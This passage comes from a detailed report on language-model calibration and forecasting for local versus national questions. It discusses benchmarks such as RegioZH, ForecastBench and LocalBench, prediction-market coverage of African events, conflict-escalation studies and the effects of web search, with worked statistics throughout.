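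MSQA is larger and covers more models, but it has no national set either. When Chen and colleagues asked models to state their confidence, ECE ranged from 0.34 for GPT-5.2 to 0.68 for the open model Qwen3-Next. Most models were right only 20% to 50% of the time when they stated more than 90% confidence. Part of this overconfidence may come from the prompt, which told models they were cultural experts with encyclopedic knowledge but also asked them not to overstate what they knew.

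### Regional varieties of Chinese

*RegioZH* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured calibration separately for five places where people write Chinese. The test has 2,607 multiple-choice questions about local expressions. In Malaysia and Singapore, for example, a phrase that literally means "kick a ball" can refer to Milo, a chocolate malt drink. A model must pick a reply that fits the correct meaning of the phrase, and many questions have two or three right options. Human accuracy ranged from 78% to 86% across the regions.

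The researchers measured calibration in three open models. With four options, there are 15 possible sets of one or more options. The researchers had the model score every set and turned the scores into probabilities:

probability of a set = exp(s/T) / sum of exp(s/T) over all sets

Here s is the score, the logarithm of the likelihood the model assigns to that answer, and T is the temperature. At T = 1, the formula leaves the model's scores as they are. Raising T makes the probabilities more even, and adjusting T in this way is called temperature scaling. With two candidates whose scores differ by 2, the higher-scoring one gets 88% at T = 1 and 73% at T = 2. Accuracy stays the same because the order of the candidates doesn't change.

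The table shows the average accuracy of 11 models when they wrote out their answers, followed by the ECE of the three models at T = 1 and T = 2.

| Place | Accuracy, 11 models | GLM-4-32B | Qwen3-30B | SeaLLMs-v3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | 60.9% | 0.39, 0.18 | 0.62, 0.56 | 0.19, 0.06 |
| Mainland China | 58.1% | 0.52, 0.31 | 0.53, 0.43 | 0.33, 0.11 |
| Malaysia | 54.2% | 0.41, 0.22 | 0.38, 0.22 | 0.21, 0.06 |
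| Hong Kong | 39.4% | 0.21, 0.07 | 0.23, 0.13 | 0.12, 0.09 |
| Singapore | 31.5% | 0.66, 0.42 | 0.73, 0.59 | 0.42, 0.21 |

All three models were worst calibrated on Singapore. GLM-4's results seem to be especially good evidence that calibration depends on place, because it got 39.8% of the questions right for both Hong Kong and Singapore, but its expected calibration error was 0.21 for Hong Kong and 0.66 for Singapore.

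The comparison is misleading, though, because the accuracy comes from answers the models wrote out, while the ECE comes from the scores of the 15 sets. On the Singapore questions, Qwen3 got 36.5% right when it wrote out its answers. Taking its highest-scoring set as the answer gave 6.4% accuracy, about the same as random guessing, with an average confidence of 79%. Its ECE of 0.73 therefore applies to a way of answering that users would never see.

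The number of right options per question may explain part of the difference between regions. When Zheng and colleagues adjusted accuracy so that every region had the same mix of questions with one, two and three right options, Singapore's average rose by 8 points and Hong Kong's fell by 10. They didn't make the same adjustment for calibration. If the scoring procedure favors short answers, it will do worst in regions where questions tend to have several right options.

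Calibration also wasn't consistently better for places with more text about them. Far more people write Chinese in Mainland China than in Hong Kong or Malaysia, but all three models had a higher ECE on Mainland questions than on Hong Kong or Malaysian ones. Since the questions test the meaning of words, the effect of a place can't be separated from the effect of its variety of Chinese. The Hong Kong questions, for instance, are largely in Cantonese.

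Temperature scaling lowered the ECE, but no single temperature suited every place. SeaLLMs-v3 was best calibrated on Hong Kong at T = 1.5, with an ECE of 0.05, and became worse at T = 2. On Singapore its ECE was still falling at T = 2, where it was 0.21. A temperature that suits one place can leave a model overconfident about another, so it may be worth fitting a separate correction for each.

### How many questions a comparison needs

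A difference in ECE between two sets could come from the particular questions the tester happened to choose. The usual way to measure this uncertainty is the bootstrap, which simulates choosing the questions again:

1. Draw 200 questions at random from the 200 national ones, putting each back after drawing it, so that some appear twice and others not at all. Do the same for the local set.
2. Calculate the ECE of each sample and subtract the national one from the local one.
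3. Repeat this about 2,000 times, as Kale did for single scores.
4. Take the range that contains the middle 95% of the differences.

In the worked example, the difference in ECE is 0.275, with an interval from about 0.19 to 0.34. The interval is clearly above zero, so the local set is worse calibrated. The difference in AUROC is 0.02, with an interval from about −0.08 to 0.12, so the data can't show whether ranking is worse on local questions.

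If the tester built the questions as matched pairs, each draw should take a whole pair. Questions from the same source should also stay together. For example, all the questions about a town should be drawn as a group. A model that has read a lot about one town will probably do well on all the questions about it, so ten questions about one town carry less information than ten about different towns. If the errors within a town have a correlation of 0.1, then 200 questions about 20 towns carry only about as much information as 105 independent ones.

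Small sets also inflate the ECE. Chance creates gaps between confidence and accuracy, and because the ECE uses their absolute values, they add up instead of canceling out. A perfectly calibrated model with 200 answers spread evenly over ten confidence groups would have an ECE of about 0.07 on average, compared with about 0.04 for 750 answers. A model will therefore look worse calibrated on a local set that is smaller than the national one, even if it isn't. Using sets of equal size avoids most of the problem. The tester can also report overconfidence, meaning average confidence minus accuracy, which doesn't have this bias. In the example, overconfidence is 0.005 on national questions and 0.30 on local ones.

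The number of questions needed depends on the size of the difference the tester wants to detect. For overconfidence, a standard approximation is:

questions per set = 7.85 × (v₁ + v₂) / d²

Here d is the true difference, and v₁ and v₂ are the variances of confidence minus outcome (1 or 0) in the two sets. The factor 7.85 gives an 80% chance that a 95% interval will exclude zero. The table uses the variances from the worked example, 0.16 and 0.225, and a similar calculation for AUROC.

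| True difference between the sets | Questions per set, overconfidence | Questions per set, AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 75 | 110 |
| 0.10 | 300 | 430 |
| 0.05 | 1,200 | 1,700 |

Detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many questions. Kale's 201 local questions are enough to detect the large increases in calibration error, but far too few to detect a drop in AUROC of 0.03 or 0.05. MSQA has 1,064 questions, and the bootstrap margin on a model's overall score was about 2.5 points. But each language group has only 80 to 151 questions, and with 80, a score of 50% could be off by 11 points by chance alone. RegioZH has more than 500 questions per region, so chance can't explain a difference of 0.45 in ECE between Hong Kong and Singapore. More questions of the same kind would narrow the interval around that difference but would not remove the mismatch in the number of correct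 options.

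## Forecasting local events

A forecasting question asks about something that has not happened yet, so the answer cannot be in a model's training data. The model gives a probability, such as a 70% chance that the Watertown council will approve next year's budget by the end of June. Because this probability is the model's confidence, researchers can calculate the Brier score and the ECE directly from the forecasts and the outcomes.

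Having little training data about Watertown may hurt a model less in forecasting than in recall. Most councils pass most budgets, and a model can use this base rate to make a reasonable forecast about a council absent from its training data. It will probably be wrong in an unusual year, when only the local paper reports signs of a budget fight.

Forecasting tests rarely sort their questions by place, and those that do tend to compare countries rather than towns. Most of the evidence is therefore about countries that get little coverage.

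### Which events become questions

ForecastBench, which the Forecasting Research Institute runs, poses 500 yes-or-no questions every two weeks. According to *How well can large language models predict the future?* by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, half are dataset questions, which a program writes from templates and regularly updated data. The data come from ACLED (political violence and protests), DBnomics and FRED (economic statistics), Yahoo Finance and Wikipedia. The other half are market questions from four forecasting platforms: Manifold, Metaculus, Polymarket and the RAND Forecasting Initiative. Some of these are prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. A contract that pays $1 and sells for 36 cents implies a 36% chance that the event will happen.

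One dataset question from September 2025 was whether the Philippines would have more riots over a 30-day period than in an average 30 days of the previous year. The same template works for any place in the database, even one that few people write about. Market questions exist only if someone on a platform thinks them worth posting. Those in the same round included whether a human would set foot on Mars by 2030 and whether the United States would report 10,000 cases of H5 bird flu.

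Other tests also favor widely followed events. Metaculus gives two typical questions from its early 2026 contest between AI forecasting programs: how many vehicles Tesla would deliver worldwide in the first quarter, and whether OpenAI would file to go public before March 15. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026) includes only events that many people follow, such as the earnings of the largest US companies and the decisions of major central banks. That rule suits the paper's purpose, but it excludes nearly every local event.

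Good Judgment, a company that sells forecasts, makes a related complaint in *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* (2026). It says its clients mostly ask about new situations with little data, while the benchmark is strongest on questions with long historical records. The company has a commercial reason to make this complaint, but it applies even more to questions about towns.

### Where models stand on ForecastBench

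In October 2025, superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts) led ForecastBench with a difficulty-adjusted Brier score of 0.081, compared with 0.101 for the best model, GPT-4.5. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The leading system, from Cassi AI, combines several models with searches for current information. It was also the first system to rank above the superforecasters on market questions.

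The superforecasters made their predictions in July 2024, so the comparison relies on extrapolating to newer questions. In *Not So Fast*, a reply to the parity claim, Good Judgment objects that the superforecasters worked largely alone and did little to update their forecasts, although they do better in teams. A comparison with current human forecasts also shows a very small gap. In Wilson (2026), *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI programs by 0.26 points per question, far too little to rule out chance.

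The market questions are less of a test than they seem. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, analysed 423,396 ForecastBench forecasts using the benchmark's index:

Brier index = 100 × (1 − √Brier score)

On ForecastBench, always answering 50% scores 50 and perfect forecasts score 100. On August 11, 2026, Cassi's system had a score of 76.6 on market questions, and the superforecasters had 75.6. But forecasters on these questions can see the platform's price from ten days before the deadline, and copying it would have scored about 70.9. ForecastBench's basic runs of its models, without search or other tools, scored 68.1 with the price and 51.5 without it.

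No prediction market covers the Watertown budget, so a model asked about it would have no price to start from. Without prices or search, the newer models that Wang and colleagues tested did little better than ForecastBench's basic runs. The group included GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.5, but its best score was 55.0. Matching superforecasters on questions that come with a market price is therefore weak evidence of how well a model forecasts local events.

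### Which African events get a market

Adegbenro (2026), in *What Prediction Markets Can See*, studied which events get contracts on prediction markets. He collected 6,047 contracts about Africa and Latin America from Polymarket and the US-based Kalshi. Between January 2022 and November 2025, the platforms listed 292 contracts on the Africa Cup of Nations football tournament, 4 directly on the civil war in Sudan, and 3 on Nigeria's 2023 presidential election.

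Counting contracts exaggerates the contrast, because a tournament has dozens of matches and 264 of the football contracts were on single matches. But the amounts traded are just as lopsided, with about $54.4 million for the tournament, $41,000 for Sudan and $4,600 for the Nigerian election.

Adegbenro's explanation is that platforms list what they can settle easily. He calls this property settlement legibility and scores it from 0 to 4 by adding two ratings, each from 0 to 2:

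- Repeatability: a scheduled match or election gets 2, an event that recurs irregularly, such as a coup, gets 1, and a one-off gets 0.
- Clear evidence: an official score or certified vote gets 2, a reported act that someone has to classify, such as a resignation, gets 1, and a matter of judgment, such as who controls a city, gets 0.

He wrote the rules before anyone scored the events, and two AI models from different families applied them independently. Their ratings agreed closely with each other and with those of a human who scored a sample without seeing them. Sports and elections averaged almost 4, followed by politics and governance at 2.52, foreign policy at 1.36, and conflict and security at 0.67.

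The Nigerian election does not fit this explanation well, because a scheduled vote with an official result should have the same top score as a football match. Timing may partly explain the mismatch, since trading on African subjects other than sports grew from $0.26 million in 2023 to $7.94 million in 2025.

To test the explanation, Adegbenro compiled 131 civic events from sources outside the platforms, such as election calendars and databases of coups. Of these, 52 had at least one contract. Before looking at the results, he set two criteria for success. The share of events with a contract had to be at least 20 percentage points higher in the most legible third than in the least legible third. Legibility also had to predict whether an event had a contract at the 5% significance level, after adjusting for region and for public attention, which he measured by views of the country's Wikipedia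 page.

| Type of event | Legibility | Events | Share with a contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elections | 4 | 97 | 45.4% |
| Referendums | 3 | 17 | 11.8% |
| Coups, new conflicts and irregular exits of leaders | 1 | 17 | 35.3% |

The test missed both criteria, with a gap of 10.1 points and a p-value of 0.056. Adegbenro reports it as failed, but notes that it had too few events to detect anything but a large effect. A version limited to elections and referendums passed, but he doesn't count it because he would be choosing it after seeing the results. The evidence that markets favor events that are easy to settle is therefore suggestive at best. Whatever the explanation, markets cover African football far better than African politics.

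A test built from market questions can include contracts that name a thinly covered place but depend on decisions made elsewhere. In his data, Somalia has the highest trading value of any African country, $9.7 million, but $9.1 million of it is in contracts on whether the United States would take military action there. A model could forecast these well from American news alone.

Searching for place names can also sort questions incorrectly. Adegbenro's first search missed 94 of the 423 contracts about Venezuela because they named the country's leader but not the country. A broader search filed the San Jose Sharks, a Californian ice hockey team, under Costa Rica.

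### Why raw scores from different places mislead

A tester can avoid prediction markets by writing questions from public records, as ForecastBench does with its templates. But events in small places often have extreme base rates, meaning they happen in very few or nearly all cases. A forecaster who always gives the base rate, b, as the probability is calibrated and has an expected Brier score of b × (1 − b). That score is 0.25 when the event happens half the time but only 0.0475 when it happens 5% or 95% of the time.

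In the riot template, the answer is yes if the next 30 days have more riots than average. A large country has riots every month, so the answer is yes about half the time. A quiet district with one riot a year averages 0.08 riots per 30 days, so a single riot is enough for a yes, and the chance of that is about 8%.

Suppose a model forecasts 100 events in local districts and 100 in large countries. It gives every district event a 20% chance, and 8 of them happen. It gives half of the country events a 65% chance, and 35 of those 50 happen. It gives the other half a 35% chance, and 15 of those 50 happen.

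| | Districts | Countries |
|---|---|---|
| Events that happened | 8 of 100 | 50 of 100 |
| Model's Brier score | 0.088 | 0.213 |
| Brier score of the constant forecast | 0.074 | 0.250 |
| Skill | −0.20 | 0.15 |
| ECE | 0.12 | 0.05 |

By its Brier score, the model is more than twice as good on districts. Yet it tells the user nothing about which districts will have a riot, and its forecasts there are further from the truth on average. The skill row corrects for the base rate:

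skill = 1 − (model's Brier score / Brier score of the constant forecast)

A skill of 0 means the model did no better than someone who knew only the base rate, and a negative skill means it did worse.

Differences in accuracy can also mislead. Nemkova, Lingareddy and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know Conflict?*, asked GPT-4 to predict monthly deaths from conflict in five countries. They converted each prediction into one of four labels, from escalation to peace. The labels were right 83% of the time for Somalia, the less covered country, and 46% of the time for Israel. This gap may not mean that GPT-4 forecasts Somalia better, because the published precision and recall match those of a model that gave a country the same label every month. In that case, the two percentages show only how often that label was true in each country.

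### Forecasts on 3,000 Polymarket questions

Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, show how much the constant forecast matters on real questions. They gave six models 3,000 settled yes-or-no questions from Polymarket. Each model saw only the question, with no price and no search. The table covers the questions settled on or after June 30, 2025.

| Forecaster | Brier score | Skill |
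|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.183 | 0.15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.186 | 0.14 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.189 | 0.13 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.192 | 0.11 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.210 | 0.03 |
| Constant forecast | 0.216 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.234 | −0.08 |

Compared with the 0.25 that a forecaster would get by always answering 50%, a score of 0.19 looks respectable. But the constant forecast, which ignores every question's content, scores 0.216. The Claude models beat it by 0.024 to 0.033, and the larger Qwen model was not reliably better than it. (Sonnet 4.6 gave usable answers to fewer questions, so its comparison is with a constant forecast of 0.217.)

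The constant forecast has an advantage because Li and colleagues took the base rate from the same questions they used for scoring, and nobody would know that rate in advance. Taking the rate from earlier questions would be fairer, though with 1,500 questions the difference is probably small.

Another problem may make the Claude models look better than they are. Li and colleagues chose the June 2025 boundary so that all four models would be forecasting rather than remembering. But they list training cutoffs of July 2025 for Sonnet 4.5, August 2025 for Opus 4.6 and January 2026 for Sonnet 4.6, so every model except Opus 4.1 could have seen some of the outcomes in training. Opus 4.1 scored best anyway, so memory can't have helped the others much.

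The scores varied far more by subject than between Claude models. Opus 4.1 scored 0.102 on geopolitics and 0.205 on sports, but Opus 4.6 scored 0.229 on the same geopolitical questions. There were only 34 of these, so a few confident errors could explain the difference between the two models. The gap between subjects is also weak evidence of skill without the base rate for each. If 12% of the geopolitical events happened, always forecasting 12% would score 0.106, and Opus 4.1 would have barely beaten it.

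Li and colleagues sorted the questions by subject, not place, but they also compared heavily traded events with lightly traded ones. On questions settled by the end of 2024, the Claude models did at least as well on heavily traded events as on lightly traded ones. On later questions, they did worse on the heavily traded events. Li and colleagues interpret this to mean that famous events are easy when a model can remember them and hard when they are new. If so, heavy coverage could help less, or not at all, once the answer lies in the future. Different base rates in the two groups could also produce this pattern.

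ForecastBench corrects for difficulty differently, in a way that would cause problems when comparing places. For market questions, it subtracts the error of the market price, but local events have no price. For dataset questions, it estimates each question's difficulty from how all the forecasters did on it. If every model does badly on questions about South Sudan, the method will rate those questions as hard and adjust the scores to compensate, which removes the gap the tester is looking for. The constant forecast avoids this problem because it depends only on how often the events happened.

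### Articles per conflict event

The most direct evidence on forecasts and coverage comes from Nemkova (2026), in *The Limits of LLM Forecasting*, who compared 22 countries from January 2020 to February 2026. She measured how thinly the media cover each country's conflicts with a ratio:

attention ratio = average monthly articles / average monthly conflict events

Nemkova took the events from ACLED and the articles from GDELT, an archive of world news. She counted only distinct web addresses of articles, mostly in English, that GDELT had coded as reporting protest, coercion or violence. The ratio ranged from 0.29 articles per event in Myanmar to 63.9 in Israel, which she reports as a 224-fold gap.

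The ratio of articles to events separates a country's relative coverage from its fame. Ukraine had the most articles of any country, about 1.1 million, but also the most events, more than 266,000, so its ratio of 4.21 puts it in the middle group. ACLED probably misses more events in places with few journalists, so the true gap may be wider.

The ratio of coverage to conflict events works poorly for peaceful countries. Belarus and Poland, which Nemkova included as controls, are two of the four most heavily covered countries by this measure, largely because they have so few conflict events.

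### Predicting escalation in 22 countries

Nemkova then tested whether models could predict escalation, which she defined as conflict deaths over 30 days exceeding 130% of their recent level. She gave Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4o only the country's name and the dates, and scored their yes-or-no answers on 660 cases, the last 30 months for each of the 22 countries.

She compared the models with two simple methods. One always answers yes. The other is a logistic regression, a standard statistical method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes, fitted on the earlier 44 months. It used eleven features of the 30 days before the forecast period, such as total deaths and whether violence was rising, but not the country's name.

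Her measure is the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of yes answers that were followed by escalation) and recall (the share of escalations that had a yes answer):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The table groups the countries by attention ratio: up to 2, from 2 to 10, and above 10.

| | Thinly covered | Middle | Heavily covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countries | 7 | 11 | 4 |
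| Cases | 210 | 330 | 120 |
| Escalations | 53 | 74 | 5 |
| F1, always yes | 0.403 | 0.366 | 0.080 |
| F1, logistic regression | 0.400 | 0.408 | 0.370 |
| F1, Llama 3.3 70B | 0.403 | 0.386 | 0.100 |
| F1, GPT-4o | 0.323 | 0.356 | 0.000 |

Llama predicted escalation in all 210 thinly covered cases, so it got the same score on them as always answering yes would. GPT-4o predicted no escalation in any of the 120 heavily covered cases and missed all five escalations that occurred, including the one in Israel in October 2023. Over all 660 cases, the regression scored 0.402, Llama 0.374 and GPT-4o 0.333. Nemkova concludes that the models sort countries into types and don't forecast what will happen in them.

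Her figures for individual countries support that conclusion. The number of yes answers a model gave can be calculated from its precision and recall. Llama gave the same answer in all 30 months for 18 of the 22 countries, and GPT-4o did so for 14. The table shows six examples.

| Country | Articles per event | Months with escalation | Llama: months with a yes | GPT-4o: months with a yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
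| Myanmar | 0.29 | 3 | 30 | 30 |
| South Sudan | 1.02 | 9 | 30 | 24 |
| Ukraine | 4.21 | 3 | 30 | 14 |
| Lebanon | 6.51 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Iran | 12.12 | 4 | 5 | 0 |
| Israel | 63.9 | 1 | 30 | 0 |

The table also casts doubt on the role of coverage. Llama predicted escalation every month in Israel, which had the most articles per event, and in Ukraine, which had the most articles overall. Its answers seem to follow a country's reputation for war. In this study, that reputation overlaps with thin coverage, because countries with many conflict events tend to have few articles per event.

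### What the yes-or-no scores hide

The study doesn't measure calibration, because it asked for labels rather than probabilities. A yes from Llama might mean a 95% chance of escalation or only a 30% chance. Escalation followed in 25% of cases in the thinly covered group, so a 95% estimate would be severely overconfident, while a 30% estimate would be almost perfectly calibrated.

The labels also make GPT-4o look worse on heavily covered countries than it was. Escalation happened in 5 of those 120 cases, or about 4%. A perfectly calibrated model that knew only this rate would forecast 4% each time, which becomes a no if the answer must be yes or no. GPT-4o answered no every time and was right in 115 cases, but its F1 score is zero because F1 doesn't count correct noes.

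F1 has the same weakness as the raw Brier score, since it changes with the base rate. With a base rate of b, always answering yes gives an F1 of 2b / (1 + b), so this uninformative strategy scores 0.403 in the thinly covered group and 0.080 in the heavily covered one.

Five escalations, four in Iran and one in Israel, are too few for any comparison, because each one a model catches raises its recall by 20 points. The regression caught all five but also gave 17 false alarms.

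The regression had a large advantage because it used data from the 30 days before each forecast, while the models had none. Its features include a two-week baseline of deaths, similar to the one Nemkova uses to define escalation. GPT-4o's training data ended in October 2023, the second of the 30 test months. Given only a country's name and a date after its training data ends, a model can't tell a calm month from a violent one, so giving the same answer every month is close to the best it can do. The result is therefore good evidence that a country's name is not enough for a forecast, but it doesn't show that the models would fail to use recent data if given it.

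Both models are also old. GPT-4o came out in May 2024 and Llama 3.3 in December 2024, though Nemkova calls them frontier models. She notes that models trained to reason at length might behave differently.

### Adding event counts

In a second arm of the study, Nemkova added recent data to each prompt, giving the number of conflict events in each of three months. The scores mostly fell. Llama's F1 dropped from 0.403 to 0.342 in the thinly covered group and from 0.386 to 0.212 in the middle group. GPT-4o's dropped from 0.323 to 0.167 and from 0.356 to 0.165 in the same groups. In the heavily covered group, where both models had scored near zero without the data, Llama's F1 rose to 0.150 and GPT-4o's to 0.188.

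Nemkova's explanation is that the models don't know what an event count means in a given country. In her example, 200 events in three months would be ordinary in Myanmar but alarming in South Sudan. She concludes that adding evidence to the prompt is not a viable fix.

The underlying counts are more favorable to Llama. The next table derives them from the published precision and recall for the thinly covered group, which had 53 cases with escalation and 157 without.

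| Method | Escalations caught | False alarms | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always yes | 53 (100%) | 157 (100%) | 0.403 |
| Logistic regression | 34 (64%) | 83 (53%) | 0.400 |
| Llama, name only | 53 (100%) | 157 (100%) | 0.403 |
| Llama, with event counts | 21 (40%) | 49 (31%) | 0.342 |
| GPT-4o, name only | 32 (60%) | 113 (72%) | 0.323 |
| GPT-4o, with event counts | 8 (15%) | 35 (22%) | 0.167 |

A useful forecaster answers yes more often before an escalation than before a quiet month. Given only the name, Llama answered yes about equally often in both cases. Given the event counts, it answered yes in 40% of the cases with escalation and 31% of those without, and its accuracy rose from 25% to 61%. Its F1 score fell because F1 favors answering yes every time. With or without the counts, GPT-4o answered yes at a higher rate in cases without escalation than in cases with it.

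The regression did only slightly better in the thinly covered countries, at 64% against 53%. With 53 escalations, the margin of error on that difference is about 15 points, so even the regression may have had no skill there. Its advantage comes mainly from the other two groups. Either conflict in the thinly covered countries is harder to predict, or the records are worse.

The extra data were also poorer than the regression's. The models received event counts, although the task was to predict deaths, and those counts stopped before the 30-day window that supplied the regression's features. Nemkova acknowledges that other kinds of evidence might work better. Giving the models the same eleven features in words would show whether they lacked the data or failed to use them.

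Asking for probabilities would require nothing extra and would let the study test calibration. Constant forecasts at each group's base rate would have Brier scores of 0.189 for the thinly covered countries and 0.040 for the heavily covered ones, so only skill and calibration error would be comparable between the groups. By the earlier sample-size approximation, 210 thinly covered cases and 120 heavily covered ones could reveal a difference in overconfidence of about 10 points. The detectable difference would actually be somewhat larger, because months from the same country resemble each other.

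### Survey answers

Accuracy also varied by country in *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action* (2026), which compared models' predictions with survey results rather than future events. The errors were larger in poorer countries and in those where fewer people use the internet. National income accounted for 11% to 27% of the variation in error between countries, depending on the model, and internet use for 8% to 24%. These figures don't show whether the models were less sure where they were less accurate.

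### Forecasting below the national level

Statistical forecasts already cover areas smaller than a country. Nemkova and colleagues' study of five countries cites ViEWS, a project that forecasts political violence for areas within countries, and a public set of monthly conflict forecasts for districts. Asking a language model similar questions would let a tester compare its forecasts for a district with its forecasts for the whole country, and compare both with those of a statistical method.

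ForecastBench's template about riots would suit such a test, but the base rates differ. A quiet district that averages one riot a year has at least one in about 8% of 30-day periods, while a large country has an above-average month about half the time. Giving the district a longer period would bring the rates closer, since its chance of at least one riot passes 50% after a little more than eight months. Longer forecasts may be harder, though, so the tester should also ask some country questions over eight months.

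Errors in the records can look like errors in the forecasts. Suppose a district has a riot in 16% of periods, but reporters are so scarce that the database records riots in only half of those periods. A model that correctly forecasts 16% will seem to overestimate the risk by a factor of two, because the records show 8%. The same model would look well calibrated in a city where every riot makes the news. A tester can check a sample of the periods with no recorded riot against local radio, police logs or residents' accounts before concluding that the model is miscalibrated.

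## Adding web search

A model can't answer from memory how a town council voted last week, so many chatbots search the web when asked about recent or obscure matters. Search should help most with local questions, since models recall local facts worst. It could also improve calibration by giving the model evidence on which to base its confidence. For example, the model should be more confident if it finds the council's minutes than if it finds nothing. But its confidence may not match the evidence, which is often poor for local questions.

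### Where a local search can fail

Suppose someone asks a chatbot who is president of the Watertown Town Council. The table lists five things that can go wrong and the likely effect of each if the model doesn't detect it.

| What goes wrong | Accuracy | Abstention | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody published the answer | About the same as from memory | Should rise | Should fall, unless the model takes silence as evidence |
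| A page has the answer, but the search tool hasn't indexed it | About the same as from memory | Should rise | Should fall, as above |
| The results concern another place | Falls, often to a plausible wrong name | Stays low, because the model has a name to give | Stays high |
| A national source displaces the local one | Holds for the main facts, falls for details | Stays low | Stays high |
| The model misjudges what it reads | Falls despite good evidence | Varies | Often stays high |

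A model can't tell from search results alone whether an answer was never published or its search tool missed it. Gao and colleagues note that search engines rarely index small outlets, local forums and municipal reports in full. Publishers' choices also affect what a search finds. OpenAI tells site owners to let its crawler in if they want to appear in ChatGPT search. IPPR, a British think tank, found in *Revealed* (2026) that AI tools may leave out news outlets that block access. City AM's *BBC left out of ChatGPT AI news sources* reports that ChatGPT and Gemini cited the BBC in none of their answers in that analysis, although it is Britain's most widely used news source.

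An empty search should affect confidence differently depending on the place. Suppose half of the events people ask about really happened, and a search never turns up a report of an event that didn't. If it finds nothing, the chance that the event happened anyway is

chance = p(1 − c) / (p(1 − c) + 1 − p)

Suppose half of the events a model is asked about happened, and a search finds a report of a real event 95% of the time for national events and 30% of the time for local ones. After an empty search, there is still a 5% chance that a national event happened and a 41% chance that a local one did. A model that says "no, that didn't happen" with 95% confidence after every empty search would be calibrated on national events but right only 59% of the time on local ones.

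Place names can also be ambiguous. There are Watertowns in Massachusetts, New York, Wisconsin and South Dakota, and ChatGPT may not be able to tell which one a person means, because its use of device location is optional. A question that names the country can still get an answer for the wrong region. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact found in *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* that several chatbots gave rules from one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied in all four nations.

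Local reporting can also be indexed but ranked too low for a model to read it. The editor of the *Manchester Evening News* told Abu-Fadel (2026), in *Manchester Evening News editor says Google AI summaries hurt local journalism*, that the paper had 28 journalists covering an attack on a Manchester synagogue, but its coverage appeared on page eight of Google's results. A model that reads only the top five or ten results would miss it.

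The best evidence on how models misjudge what they read comes from Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *NOVA*. They gave general-knowledge questions to four small open models, along with passages that a standard search method found in Wikipedia. The average ECE was between 0.41 and 0.58, depending on the model and the method. In a more controlled test, two of the models saw a passage containing the answer, either alone or with two others that another model had written:

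- When the extra passages were unrelated, or related but useless, average confidence rose.
- When they contradicted the right passage, confidence stayed about the same, but ECE rose by about a third and AUROC fell by 9% in one model and 16% in the other.

Not every model behaves this way. In medical tests, *Understanding the Impact of Confidence in Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2024) found that two models' calibration improved when documents contained the answer and worsened when the documents were unrelated.

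If confidence depends on having results, and not on whether they contain the answer, search can create a calibration gap between places even when the model reads equally well about both. Let f be the share of questions for which the search returns a page with the answer:

accuracy = f × (accuracy with the page) + (1 − f) × (accuracy without it)

Suppose a model answers 90% of questions correctly when search finds the page with the answer and 30% when it doesn't, but states 90% confidence either way. If search finds the page for 90% of national questions and 40% of local ones, the model's accuracy is 84% on national questions and 54% on local ones, so its expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.06 and 0.36. If it instead stated 30% confidence whenever the page was missing, its ECE would be zero on both sets, with no change in accuracy.

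### Search on the county questions

LocalBench, the set of questions about US counties, includes two models that Gao and colleagues ran both with and without search.

| | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1 with search | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-numerical questions right | 47.0% | 35.6% | 52.5% | 56.8% |
| Non-numerical questions answered | 100% | 92.9% | 100% | 91.7% |
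| Numerical questions right | 6.2% | 15.5% | 12.8% | 12.8% |
| Numerical questions answered | 100% | 92.0% | 100% | 100% |

Search improved Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy by 4.3 points, not the 13.6 points given in the abstract. The larger figure is the gap between Pro with search and Gemini 2.5 Flash, a smaller model, which scored 43.2% without search. The same mix-up seems to explain a reported gain of 5.3 points on numerical questions, where Flash got 7.5% right and Pro got 12.8% with or without search. The reported loss of 11.4 points for GPT-4.1 is correct.

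Abstention explains only part of that loss. GPT-4.1 declined to answer 7.1% of the non-numerical questions when it could search, so at least 4.3 points of the fall must come from wrong answers. Gemini's abstentions may have made its answers more reliable. If the grader counted abstentions as wrong, Gemini was right on 62% of the questions it attempted with search, compared with 52.5% without.

Gao and colleagues attribute the difference to how well each model integrates what it retrieves. The format of the answers could also have played a part. When GPT-4.1 searched, its score for overlap with the wording of the reference answers fell from 52.5 to 27.9, while Gemini's hardly changed. The researchers capped every answer at 256 tokens (pieces of text, usually a word or less), which might have cut off long answers with citations before they answered the question.

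Search more than doubled GPT-4.1's accuracy on the numerical questions, probably because the census figures are on public websites. Gemini's scores were identical with and without search, so it may not have searched for these questions.

These results show that adding search can lower accuracy on local questions, at least for models from 2025. They don't include national questions, so they can't show whether search narrows the gap between local and national questions.

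### Search on the invented news stories

Yao and colleagues also added search to their test of claims from invented news stories. They used each of the 697 claims from GPT-4o's stories as a Google query and gave GPT-4o short extracts from the top five results.

| | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|
| Right verdict, with sound reasoning or none given | 344 (49%) | 482 (69%) |
| Right verdict, wrong reasoning | 5 (0.7%) | 11 (1.6%) |
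| Wrong verdict | 33 (4.7%) | 92 (13%) |
| Abstention | 315 (45%) | 112 (16%) |
| Share of verdicts that were right | 91% | 84% |

With search, GPT-4o gave 144 more right verdicts and 59 more wrong ones, and a smaller share of its verdicts were right. Yao and colleagues didn't ask the model how confident it was, so the effect on calibration depends on the confidence it would have stated. If it had stated 90% for every verdict, its ECE would have been 0.01 without search and 0.06 with it. To stay calibrated, it would have needed noticeably lower confidence on many of the claims it had declined to judge without search.

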